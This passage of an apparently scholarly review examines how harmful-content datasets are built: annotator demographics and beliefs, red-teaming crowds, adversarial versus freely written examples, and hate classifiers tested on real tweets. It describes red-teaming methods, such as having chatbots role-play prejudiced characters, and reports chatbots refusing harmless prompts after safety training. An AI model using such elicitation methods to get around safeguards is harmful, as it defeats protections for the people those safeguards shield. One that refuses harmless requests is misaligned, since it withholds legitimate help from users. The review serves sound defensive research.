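*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared samples of similar size from three attack collections and from chatbot conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. A program grouped all of them into 20 topics. Two topics, advice and a mixture of software and image analysis, covered 44% of the flagged conversations but only 0.6% of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' collection and about 1% in each of the other two. Users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, so many of these conversations may have involved no harm. The comparison still shows that people trying to break a chatbot rarely try the ordinary requests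 on which it fails.

The make-up of a team affects what its members know. Of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 crowdworkers, 115 completed a demographic survey. Ninety-four of them were white, one was Hispanic and none gave an age under 25. About two thirds had a degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether people from different groups wrote different attacks.

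Vidgen and colleagues' final team of 20 was 65% female, 70% white and 60% British. All were under 40, and 70% had a postgraduate degree. Since 55% had been targets of online abuse, many knew some kinds of hate from experience. But nobody identified solely as Black or Asian; the team members who weren't white identified as Middle Eastern (20%) or as having two or more ethnicities (10%). Black people were the most common target in the dataset, with 2,278 entries. The writers must have invented much of this hate as outsiders or borrowed it from the forums they read in the last two rounds.

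### How labellers' beliefs affect their labels

Labellers can disagree about a text even when they understand it equally well. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing but no prejudice, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

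People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation in one measure that the other can account for, which here is about a third. More conservative people also rated the posts as less racist (−0.44), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

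Gender and race mattered less. Women rated the anti-Black posts as more racist than men did (Cohen's d = 0.34, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.34 standard deviations). Black participants found the posts somewhat more offensive than white participants did (d = 0.30), with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 on a five-point scale. Both groups found the posts offensive, so a yes-or-no label might have come out the same.

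Most of the correlations for the other posts were weak. People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Those with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to see racism in the harmless posts in African American English, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second study, with 571 posts, conservatives again rated posts in this dialect as more racist. Participants' own race made no clear difference to these ratings in either study.

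Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of hate, so labellers who follow a detailed policy would probably differ less. Some of these differences may still reach finished products. For anti-Black posts, the scores of Google's Perspective classifier correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The gap falls just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot.

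### Does demographic background matter?

Beliefs are hard to ask about, so most projects record only age, gender and ethnicity, and many don't record even those. *Web(er) of Hate* found 33 hate speech datasets that report labellers' ages, and more than twice as many built by keyword search. Small, uniform groups of labellers are still common. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used 16 labellers, all men from the same country. *Paved with True Intents* used six students aged about 20 to 25.

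In the second case, the way the researchers divided the work made it riskier to use so few annotators. They selected prompts that a group of classifiers was unsure about, split the range of scores into six equal bands and gave each student one band, about 320 prompts on average. This spread the work evenly, but if one student was unusually strict, the labels for a whole band would be too strict. The students practised on 30 shared prompts first, which would have reduced the differences between them. Giving each student a random sixth of the prompts would have avoided the problem without adding any work.

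Researchers have built datasets to measure how annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings. In the main part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 people for careless work, each conversation had 104 ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with a second set from raters in India and the United States. It found that ethnicity, gender and age affected ratings in combination, and that their effects also depended on how harmful the conversation was. Comparing all men with all women can therefore miss a difference that exists only within one ethnic group.

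More recent findings differ on how much demographics matter. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for polarised items, where the ratings form two separate peaks. They tested whether people in one demographic group were more or less divided than random groups of the same size. Gender and ethnicity had statistically significant effects in most of the four datasets, but the effects were usually small. On a scale from −1 to 1, they were 0.03 for men and 0.09 for Black raters in the larger DICES set. The biggest effect, 0.53 for transgender labellers in another dataset, is based on only 31 cases.

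The direction of the effects is hard to interpret. The effect for Black raters was positive in one DICES set and negative in the other. The paper is also inconsistent about what the sign means. A group that agrees internally gets a negative value under the formula, but in the text, a negative value indicates a divided group.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found even less effect of demographic traits. They analysed four datasets with a statistical model that accounts for how strict or lenient each labeller generally is. Otherwise, one very strict 60-year-old who labels 50 posts can be counted as 50 pieces of evidence that older people are strict. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the posts, such as the number of hateful words. One exception was in a set of Reddit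 comments, where hateful words influenced older labellers more than younger ones. An earlier analysis of the same comments had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest this was because it didn't account for differences between individual labellers.

Other evidence points to modest effects. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for about 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, so the labellers' demographics could account for at most 8%. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave language models information about who had labelled each text and asked them to predict that person's label. On a hate speech dataset with 819 labellers, the better of their two methods raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. On an emotion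 dataset, the gain was 5 to 7 points.

These results are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues, who also found that labels were much more strongly linked to labellers' beliefs than to their gender or race. They chose posts to bring out disagreement, whereas an ordinary dataset contains many texts that nearly everyone judges alike. Balancing a team by age and gender may therefore change the labels very little. Bias is most likely in the labels for contested material, where it would help to know labellers' views on hate speech as well as their demographics.

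### Remedies for a writer's style

Holding out writers is the best way to detect a style problem, but it doesn't fix the problem. Some writers' entries go only into the test set, so the classifier can't learn their habits in training. The result depends on which writers are held out. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 9.5 points for one group of unseen writers and rose by 6.5 for another. Vidgen and colleagues held out only one to four writers per round. A team can get a steadier estimate by training several models and holding out a different writer each time. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on new writers during data collection, when there is still time to recruit more.

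Capping each writer's share of the dataset limits how much a few writers can dominate it. If nobody may write more than a share c of the dataset, the effective number of writers is at least 1/c, so a cap of 5% guarantees at least 20. But the best writers then have to stop early, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some of their crowdworkers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies.

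Small teams can't use a strict cap, since ten people can't all write less than 10% of the entries. They can instead ask each writer for equal numbers of harmful and harmless entries, so that recognising the writer doesn't by itself reveal the label. Contrast pairs should help further if the same person writes both halves, because most of their phrasing then appears under both labels.

Publishing a code for each entry's writer takes almost no effort. Vidgen and colleagues did this, so anyone can calculate the effective number of writers in their dataset or hold out different writers. On a team of 20, a code combined with a writer's age, nationality and ethnicity could identify that person. Researchers can avoid this by publishing such details only as totals for the team, as Vidgen and colleagues did.

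### Recruiting people whom the abuse targets

Limiting how many examples each annotator writes doesn't help if the other annotators know no more than she does. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans regard as inferior. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice. Many used their own experience. For example, a private tutor asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

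An outsider might not have thought of that scene, but the study had no outsiders for comparison. The study also shows that annotators who bring new knowledge don't necessarily write prompts in varied forms. The researchers offered sample prompts to adapt, and in 37 of the 82 attempts, participants asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. One participant did this in five of eight attempts and mainly changed the role.

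The work was also upsetting. Participants' distress rose by about one standard deviation (d = 1.08), even though the researchers had excluded seven volunteers who showed possible signs of trauma. Of the 20 participants, 14 said they would have liked more time, but five reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended further support. A project that recruits people because of the abuse they face should therefore keep sessions short and make it easy to stop.

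Weidinger and colleagues used a program to tell each of their 225 attackers which safety rule to break, how aggressively to try and, for hate and stereotypes, which group to target. In half of the hate and stereotype cases, the attacker belonged to the targeted group. The researchers also used labellers from the targeted group and report that these labellers were more sensitive to harm. The conversations covered the intended subjects more evenly than the two earlier collections did. But assigned subjects cover only the harms that the organisers have thought of, so it makes sense to let attackers choose some subjects themselves.

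### More labellers for each item

Adding labellers reduces random mistakes. If each labeller is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 10% of the time and a majority vote of five is wrong 6% of the time. But adding labellers doesn't help if they all miss the same thing.

The DICES data suggest that annotators often miss the same problems. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority vote of their large, diverse group with the labels of in-house safety experts, and the two differed on 34% of the conversations. The experts saw a problem that the majority didn't in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts aren't necessarily right, since they wrote the guidelines and may care about breaches that ordinary users don't mind. But a developer who wants a classifier to apply those guidelines would get many wrong labels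 even with 104 people labeling each item.

Majority votes can also hide what a few labellers know. If two of ten labellers recognise a coded insult because it targets their own group, the other eight outvote them. Publishing the individual labels preserves the disagreement. Weidinger and colleagues instead asked two people to explain their ratings, and when the ratings were far apart, a third read both explanations before deciding. This lets one well-informed person persuade the others, and needs only two or three people per conversation.

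Measuring differences between groups of annotators takes more labellers per item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates improved little beyond 20 labellers per item, though only the DICES sets had enough ratings to test this. A team could collect 20 ratings on each of a few hundred contested items and three on each of the rest. Language models are cheaper labellers, but the labels still depend on which model is used. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested disagreed on 10–20% of items in a public safety dataset.

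### A large untrained pool or a small trained team?

A large pool produces more variety in style. Ganguli and colleagues' crowd may have had an effective number of writers as high as 77, while a team of 20 can't exceed 20. But the advantage is smaller than the headcounts of 324 and 20 suggest. When a task is open and pays per example, a few people usually write most of the examples.

A larger annotator pool does little by itself to broaden coverage. Ganguli and colleagues had more than 300 crowdworkers, but none submitted an attack that asked for malicious code, which they describe as a flaw in the finished dataset. A single line in the instructions might have produced some of these attacks. Supervisors who talk to their writers every day can also correct a problem early, as Vidgen and colleagues did with templates.

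The evidence suggests that training annotators makes their labels more consistent. When Ganguli and colleagues had three people review a sample of attacks, the reviewers and the original attacker often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa was 0.49 even for a yes-or-no judgement. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Vidgen and colleagues' trained annotators, who had a written definition, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815 in their second round. Both measures correct for chance agreement, but the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Training may also help less with subtle material, since the trained annotators' agreement later fell.

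A developer can have a small trained team do the labelling and a larger, changing group do the writing, with assigned subjects, hourly pay and a cap on each writer's share of the examples. Some of the writers can be assigned to write only test examples. At Vidgen and colleagues' rate of £16 an hour, half a day's training for 180 more writers would cost about £11,500 in wages. Expert supervision and welfare support are harder to expand, so the larger group would need short assignments that require little of either.

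Geva and colleagues' method could test this arrangement. A developer would spend the same sum on a small trained team and on a large pool, train one classifier on each dataset, and test both on examples by writers from neither group. If the large pool's classifier did better, the developer could repeat the comparison with a cap on how many examples the small team's most productive writers contribute, to see how much of the difference came from a few people's habits.

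## Whether writing examples to fool a model trains better classifiers

The classifier in the four-round hate speech project improved a great deal, but the project had no comparison group of annotators who wrote hate speech without trying to fool a model. The improvement may have come simply from training on tens of thousands of new examples. To find out whether trying to fool a model adds anything, researchers need to train the same classifier separately on two equally large sets of examples, one written to fool a model and one written freely.

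In three studies published between 2019 and 2021, annotators wrote examples to fool a model. Only one study concerned offensive text. The other two used reading tasks, in which a model answers questions about a passage or judges whether a sentence follows from it.

### Offensive messages written with and without a classifier to beat

Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the language model BERT, on Wikipedia comments. They then asked crowdworkers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. In the adversarial version of the task, workers had two attempts to get each message past the classifier, and the researchers kept 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. They retrained the classifier after each round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

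For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They added nine harmless messages from friendly conversations for every offensive one, and trained a classifier on each set together with the Wikipedia comments.

In samples of 100 messages of each kind, 13% of the freely written messages contained profanity, but none of the adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23% compared with 12%) and figurative language (19% compared with 11%).

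| Test set | Original classifier | Trained with freely written messages | Trained with adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Freely written messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

These are F1 scores for the offensive class. Each retrained classifier did better on messages collected the same way as its training data, but the advantage was much larger on adversarial messages (26 points) than on freely written ones (4 points). Of the 100 offensive test messages from the last adversarial round, the classifier trained on adversarial messages caught 50 and the other caught 8.

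On the Wikipedia comments, the only real posts in the comparison, adversarial training did worst because of false alarms. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the classifier trained on adversarial messages caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 346 harmless comments. The one trained on freely written messages caught 820 and wrongly flagged about 178.

One likely cause of the false alarms is that all the adversarial messages were offensive, while the harmless messages came from polite small talk. The training data contained many insults without rude words but few harmless messages that resembled them. The threshold may also have contributed, because the researchers tuned each classifier on the same kind of messages it was trained on. A stricter threshold might have removed many of the false alarms without losing much recall. Average precision would have helped separate the two explanations, but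 the paper gives results at only one threshold.

The gains also depended on the form of the attack. Workers succeeded an average of 4.56 times out of five in the first round and 1.6 in the third. But when they could reply within a conversation, they averaged 2.89 against the classifier trained on all three rounds. A reply that encourages someone to go ahead is harmless by itself, but harmful if the other person has just asked whether to hurt themselves.

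### Why the original classifier scored zero

The original classifier was certain to score zero in the table, because the researchers kept only adversarial messages that it had marked as safe. The classifier retrained after the first round scored zero on the second round's messages for the same reason.

It is fairer to compare the classifiers on all the messages that workers submitted, including those that failed to fool a classifier. In the third round, the original classifier flagged about 17% of these messages, while the classifier retrained on two rounds flagged 81%. Retraining had made the classifier much harder to fool, but the original's score of zero understates its performance.

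Selecting examples against one model can also put related models at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, mainly studied test sets from which a program had removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model. Models built on the same pretrained model as the chosen one did disproportionately badly on the remaining examples. The ranking of the 18 models tested also changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and filtering raised the share of examples that labellers disagreed about.

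This problem doesn't explain the gap between 67.6 and 41.8, because both retrained classifiers used the same version of BERT as the original. But the adversarial test messages came from the same collection process as the adversarial training messages, which gave the classifier trained on those messages an advantage.

### A randomised comparison of question writers

If workers can choose between tasks, the more skilled ones may prefer the challenge of fooling a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ruled this out by assigning workers at random. Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the words that answered each one. Some tried to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, and the rest wrote their questions without a model.

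Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those with a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The study involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. It took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

For the BERT experiment, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the same workers' attempts, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained freely written questions. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets.

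The researchers trained three language models on each set and tested them on three adversarial datasets from earlier work and 12 other outside datasets. The table shows the average percentage of their answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model trained | Test datasets | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Freely written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
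| BERT | 12 outside | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | 12 outside | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | 12 outside | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

On the adversarial datasets, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on freely written ones. On the 12 outside datasets, every model had its highest average when trained on freely written questions. BERT did significantly better with freely written questions on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those nine.

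The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, whose own writers had to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on freely written ones. This result fits the broader pattern because DROP is itself adversarial.

Training on a random sample of attempts gave better results than training on only the successful questions in every row of the table. Workers seem to have learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the freely written questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A training set made up only of successes therefore contains few ordinary questions about dates. It probably also contains more wrong reference answers, and the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

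Adding the new questions to an existing dataset changed the result only partly. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets when trained on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2%, adding the random attempts raised it to 47.0%, and adding freely written questions raised it to 47.7%. BERT started much lower and gained from all three additions, but it also gained most from the freely written questions.

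### Twenty rounds against an updated model

One round of adversarial writing may be too few to show its effect. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a smaller task. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't, and the model classified each sentence as one or the other. Using only ten paragraphs let the researchers complete a round in about a day.

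Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences per round. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels, which left about 7,000 to 7,700 sentences per group. The training sets included sentences that had failed to fool the model.

For the main test set, three of the study's authors and five other researchers in the field wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop. The final set excluded 21 sentences that workers often labelled differently from the experts.

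The model trained on freely written sentences was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool an updated model was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on freely written sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on sentences written to fool the fixed model scored between the two. All these differences were statistically significant. People were 93.2% accurate.

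The sentences written to fool an updated model were more varied than freely written ones and contained fewer clues to their labels. A model given only the sentence, without the paragraph, predicted the correct label for 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of the freely written sentences. Writers working without a model probably fell into habits, such as using certain words in false statements, that made the label easier to predict from the sentence alone.

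Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a freely written one, so 20 adversarial rounds cost as much as about 40 rounds of free writing. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial writing better value, because free writing had almost stopped improving the model.

The advantage was also smaller for ALBERT, a model that none of the workers had tried to fool. Its accuracy was 85.8% when trained on the updated-model sentences and 83.1% when trained on the freely written ones, so it made 16% fewer errors with the updated-model sentences. On two outside datasets for the same kind of task, models trained on each of the three collections were about as accurate as the model the researchers had started with.

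### Rounds, updating or the test set?

| | Offensive messages | Questions about Wikipedia | Sentences about ten paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Model updated between rounds | Yes | No | In one group |
| Failed attempts in the training data | No | In one version | Yes |
| Better on adversarial tests | Adversarial | Usually adversarial | Not tested separately |
| Better on new non-adversarial tests | Free | Free | Adversarial, after the early rounds |
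| Better on data collected for other purposes | Free | Usually free | No clear difference |

The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement. Free writing gave better results after one round in the question study and for the first four rounds in the 20-round study, so a short project may stop before adversarial writing gives better results. But the offensive messages show no sign of this reversal. F1 on Wikipedia comments fell with each round of adversarial messages, from 81.3 to 78.9 to 78.0, and rose with each further 1,000 freely written messages, from 80.6 to 81.1 to 82.1. The number of rounds also doesn't explain why adversarial writing had no advantage on outside datasets after 20 rounds.

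Rounds aren't comparable across studies either. The 20-round study ended with about 700 examples per paragraph, while the BERT experiment on questions had about three per passage. A hate speech classifier has to handle many groups, topics and kinds of abuse, and no team could write 700 examples for every combination. Adversarial writing might therefore need far more than five rounds to overtake free writing.

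Updating the model clearly helped in the 20-round study, the only one that tested it separately. But it wasn't essential, because sentences written to fool the fixed model also trained better classifiers than freely written ones. Updating wasn't always enough either, since Dinan and colleagues updated their classifier and it still lost accuracy on Wikipedia comments.

The results depend most on the kind of test set. Training on adversarial writing gave better results when the test contained similar attacks, or difficult sentences about the paragraphs used in training. On data collected for other purposes, it usually gave worse results or made no difference. The experts' test set was not adversarial, but because they set out to write challenging examples, their sentences may resemble adversarial writing more than ordinary text. Their test therefore can't show how a classifier would perform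 on what people post.

Keeping the examples that failed to fool the model may also help. The question study found that they improved the training data, and the only clear advantage for adversarial writing on a non-adversarial test came from a study that kept them. Dinan and colleagues discarded them. A developer has already paid for these examples, so including them adds little cost beyond checking their labels.

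*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) also gives mathematical reason to doubt that progress continues from round to round. It assumes that each new classifier is wrong on at most a small share ε of its training data, and that annotators then find its errors and add them to the training data. If the starting data resemble the target data, a majority vote of the first three classifiers has an error of order ε², which is on the order of 0.25% when ε is 5%.

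The guarantee doesn't improve after three rounds. The researchers prove that in some cases the error never falls below the order of ε², however many rounds follow, because later classifiers can misclassify examples that earlier ones got right. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out the gains over 20 rounds. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because mislabelled examples look like the classifier's errors and later rounds concentrate on them.

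### Mixing a few adversarial examples into ordinary data

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to detect whether the next sentence of a story describes a character being injured. They kept the training set at 166,210 examples and replaced about 11% of them with adversarial ones. Contractors wrote some of these unaided and others with a tool that suggested word changes. The language model GPT-3 produced more by paraphrasing the unaided examples.

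The researchers then measured how long contractors took to fool each classifier. No classifier automatically scores zero on this measure. The average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. In the experiment with the tool, the contractors didn't know which classifier they were attacking.

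On about 100,000 ordinary examples, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries, and false alarms stayed at about a quarter of the harmless examples. The adversarial data may have made the results no worse because it was a small share of the training data. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the researchers had set a threshold so strict that even the original classifier missed almost nothing. They compared adversarial examples with more ordinary examples, not with freely written ones.

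### Evidence from newer models

The three comparisons of adversarial and free writing used language models released between 2018 and 2020. Adversarial writing is slower against stronger models. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduces a platform for writing examples against live models, cites a project in which crowdworkers fooled the model less than 10% of the time in the later rounds. At that rate, a team that keeps only successful examples discards more than 90% of what its writers produce.

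Experiments from 2026 test related questions with examples that software selected or altered. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two of Meta's Llama 3 chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They took 5,000 prompts from an existing collection of attacks, generated 64 replies to each and counted how many were harmful. They then compared training on the hardest half of the prompts that sometimes succeeded with training on a random half. They also tried adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, for example by using the same kind of role play.

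| Training of the larger chatbot | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

As with the Wikipedia comments, training on attacks caught more harm but caused many more false alarms. When the training also included harmless look-alikes, choosing the hardest attacks blocked more attacks but led to more refusals of harmless look-alikes. The smaller chatbot showed the same trade-off. Even the randomly chosen half consisted of prompts that had fooled the chatbot at least once, so this compares harder adversarial examples with easier ones and can't show how either would compare with freely written prompts.

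Making the adversarial examples harder may add little in other tasks as well. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on examples that a program had paraphrased to disguise them. Detectors trained on text paraphrased once also remained robust to text paraphrased twice, and training on the twice-paraphrased text improved results only marginally.

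Adding matched harmless examples had a much larger effect in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). The researchers trained a classifier to detect instructions that an attacker had hidden in content an AI agent reads. For each formatted attack, they added the same content without the attack, and a harmless request with the same formatting. In one set of tests, the classifier then wrongly flagged 11% of harmless look-alikes, down from 95%, and still caught 96% of plain-text attacks. In another set, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 10%, but the share of plain-text attacks it caught also fell, from 89% to 58%. Developers who add such examples therefore need to check that the classifier still catches attacks that don't share their formatting.

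## Whether results on written examples hold for real content

None of the studies that compared adversarial with free writing tested its classifiers on a random sample of what people post. The closest test used Wikipedia comments, on which adversarial training caused more false alarms. HateDay, a set of randomly drawn tweets, allows a test on a random sample.

### 240,000 tweets from a single day

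Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay from all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages, plus another 20,000 from each of four countries where most people tweet in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three labellers marked each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Offensive tweets contained insults, threats or swearing but didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

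On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, with shares ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were much more common, outnumbering hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

The researchers then ran up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country on the tweets, along with Google's Perspective and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. For comparison, they ran the same models on a sample of existing academic datasets and on the English functional tests in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The tests for other languages came from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts the English tests and covers all but two of the languages in HateDay.

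The classifiers' average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well classifiers detect hate on a real platform.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The three kinds of test contain very different shares of hate, and that alone would pull the scores apart. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. Precision follows from it, together with recall and prevalence:

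precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, wherever it runs.

| Test set | Share of harmful items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 69% | 98% |
| Average of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review | 36.7% | 91% |
| HateDay, India | 1.7% | 24% |
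| HateDay, average | 0.7% | 11% |
| HateDay, Kenya | 0.2% | 3% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but on the tweets it has far more harmless texts to get wrong.

Average precision also falls as prevalence falls. Random scores would get about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets, so the two results are not directly comparable. Relative to chance, 87.2% on HateCheck is a modest score, while 9.4% on the tweets is about 13 times the chance level.

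A rough calculation estimates how far a classifier's performance score should fall from prevalence alone. It assumes that the classifier's outputs for hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width, and that the two curves are as far apart on tweets as on HateCheck. The table applies this to three classifiers on the English tweets, of which 0.4% were hateful. The first comes from Vidgen and colleagues' four-round writing project, whose final model was 95% accurate on HateCheck.

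| Classifier | Average precision on HateCheck | Expected on English tweets | Actual, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the four-round project's data | 98.7% | about 43% | 4.2% (±2.2) |
| Perspective | 95.1% | about 12% | 10.1% (±3.5) |
| BERTweet hate speech model | 82.2% | about 1% | 9.0% (±3.9) |

For Perspective, prevalence can account for the whole drop. The BERTweet model did much better on tweets than expected from its HateCheck score, perhaps because HateCheck's harmless cases are designed to resemble hate, while most random tweets don't resemble it. The classifier trained on written data did about ten times worse than expected. The bell curves are a simplification, so the middle column gives only rough estimates, but the curves' shape is unlikely to explain a tenfold shortfall.

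The classifiers also ranked differently, with the best of the three on HateCheck doing worst on Twitter. Prevalence can't explain this, because all three ran on the same tweets. The English sample has only about 80 hateful tweets, so its margins of error are wide, but the separate United States sample showed the same result more clearly. On that sample, the classifier trained on written data scored 3.1%, the BERTweet model 8.2% and Perspective 12.3%.

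The academic score of 40% is harder to interpret because Tonneau and colleagues pooled existing datasets for each language, and some of the classifiers had probably trained on parts of the pool. One Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on the academic data and 3.5% on tweets. Different prevalence in the two datasets could cause much of that gap, and test examples the classifier had already seen in training could cause some of it.

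Low precision still matters to a platform, which has to detect hate at its actual prevalence. If nine in ten flagged posts are harmless, the platform can't remove flagged posts automatically. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also calculated how much hate human moderators would find if they read only the highest-scoring tweets. In most of the languages and countries, moderators would find 20–40% of the hate by reading the top 1% of tweets, compared with 1% by reading a random 1%. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. In English that is 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 28,000 hours at 20 seconds each.

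### What the classifiers got wrong

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. Of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored highest, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. Hateful and offensive tweets share many insults and swear words, and offensive tweets are far more common. Whether flagging them is an error depends on the policy. A platform that bans all personal insults would want many of them flagged, and Perspective's developers built it to find toxic comments in general.

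Some neutral tweets also scored highly. Many quoted or mentioned someone else's hate. Others would have been hateful with a few letters changed, and some were replies that the labellers couldn't judge without the rest of the conversation.

The labellers had disagreed more often about the missed tweets. These tweets also included a larger share of hate about politics and gender than the hateful tweets as a whole. Political hate was more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for eight of the 12 languages and countries, and made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample.

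The researchers measured this mismatch by comparing the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked on Twitter. The best classifier performed better in languages and countries where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no clear effect. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only 12 languages and countries, and some samples contain as few as 31 hateful tweets. Still, it agrees with the other findings on sampling that a large dataset is of limited use if it covers the wrong things.

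Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions of hate. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as harmless because capitalists aren't a protected group, while HateDay labels "Greens are vermin" as hateful. A classifier that applied HateCheck's definition perfectly would miss most of the German hate in HateDay, and writing better examples under the same definition wouldn't fix that. The writers in the four-round project used a definition centred on characteristics such as ethnic origin and religion, so they probably produced little political hate, which may explain some of their classifier's poor result.

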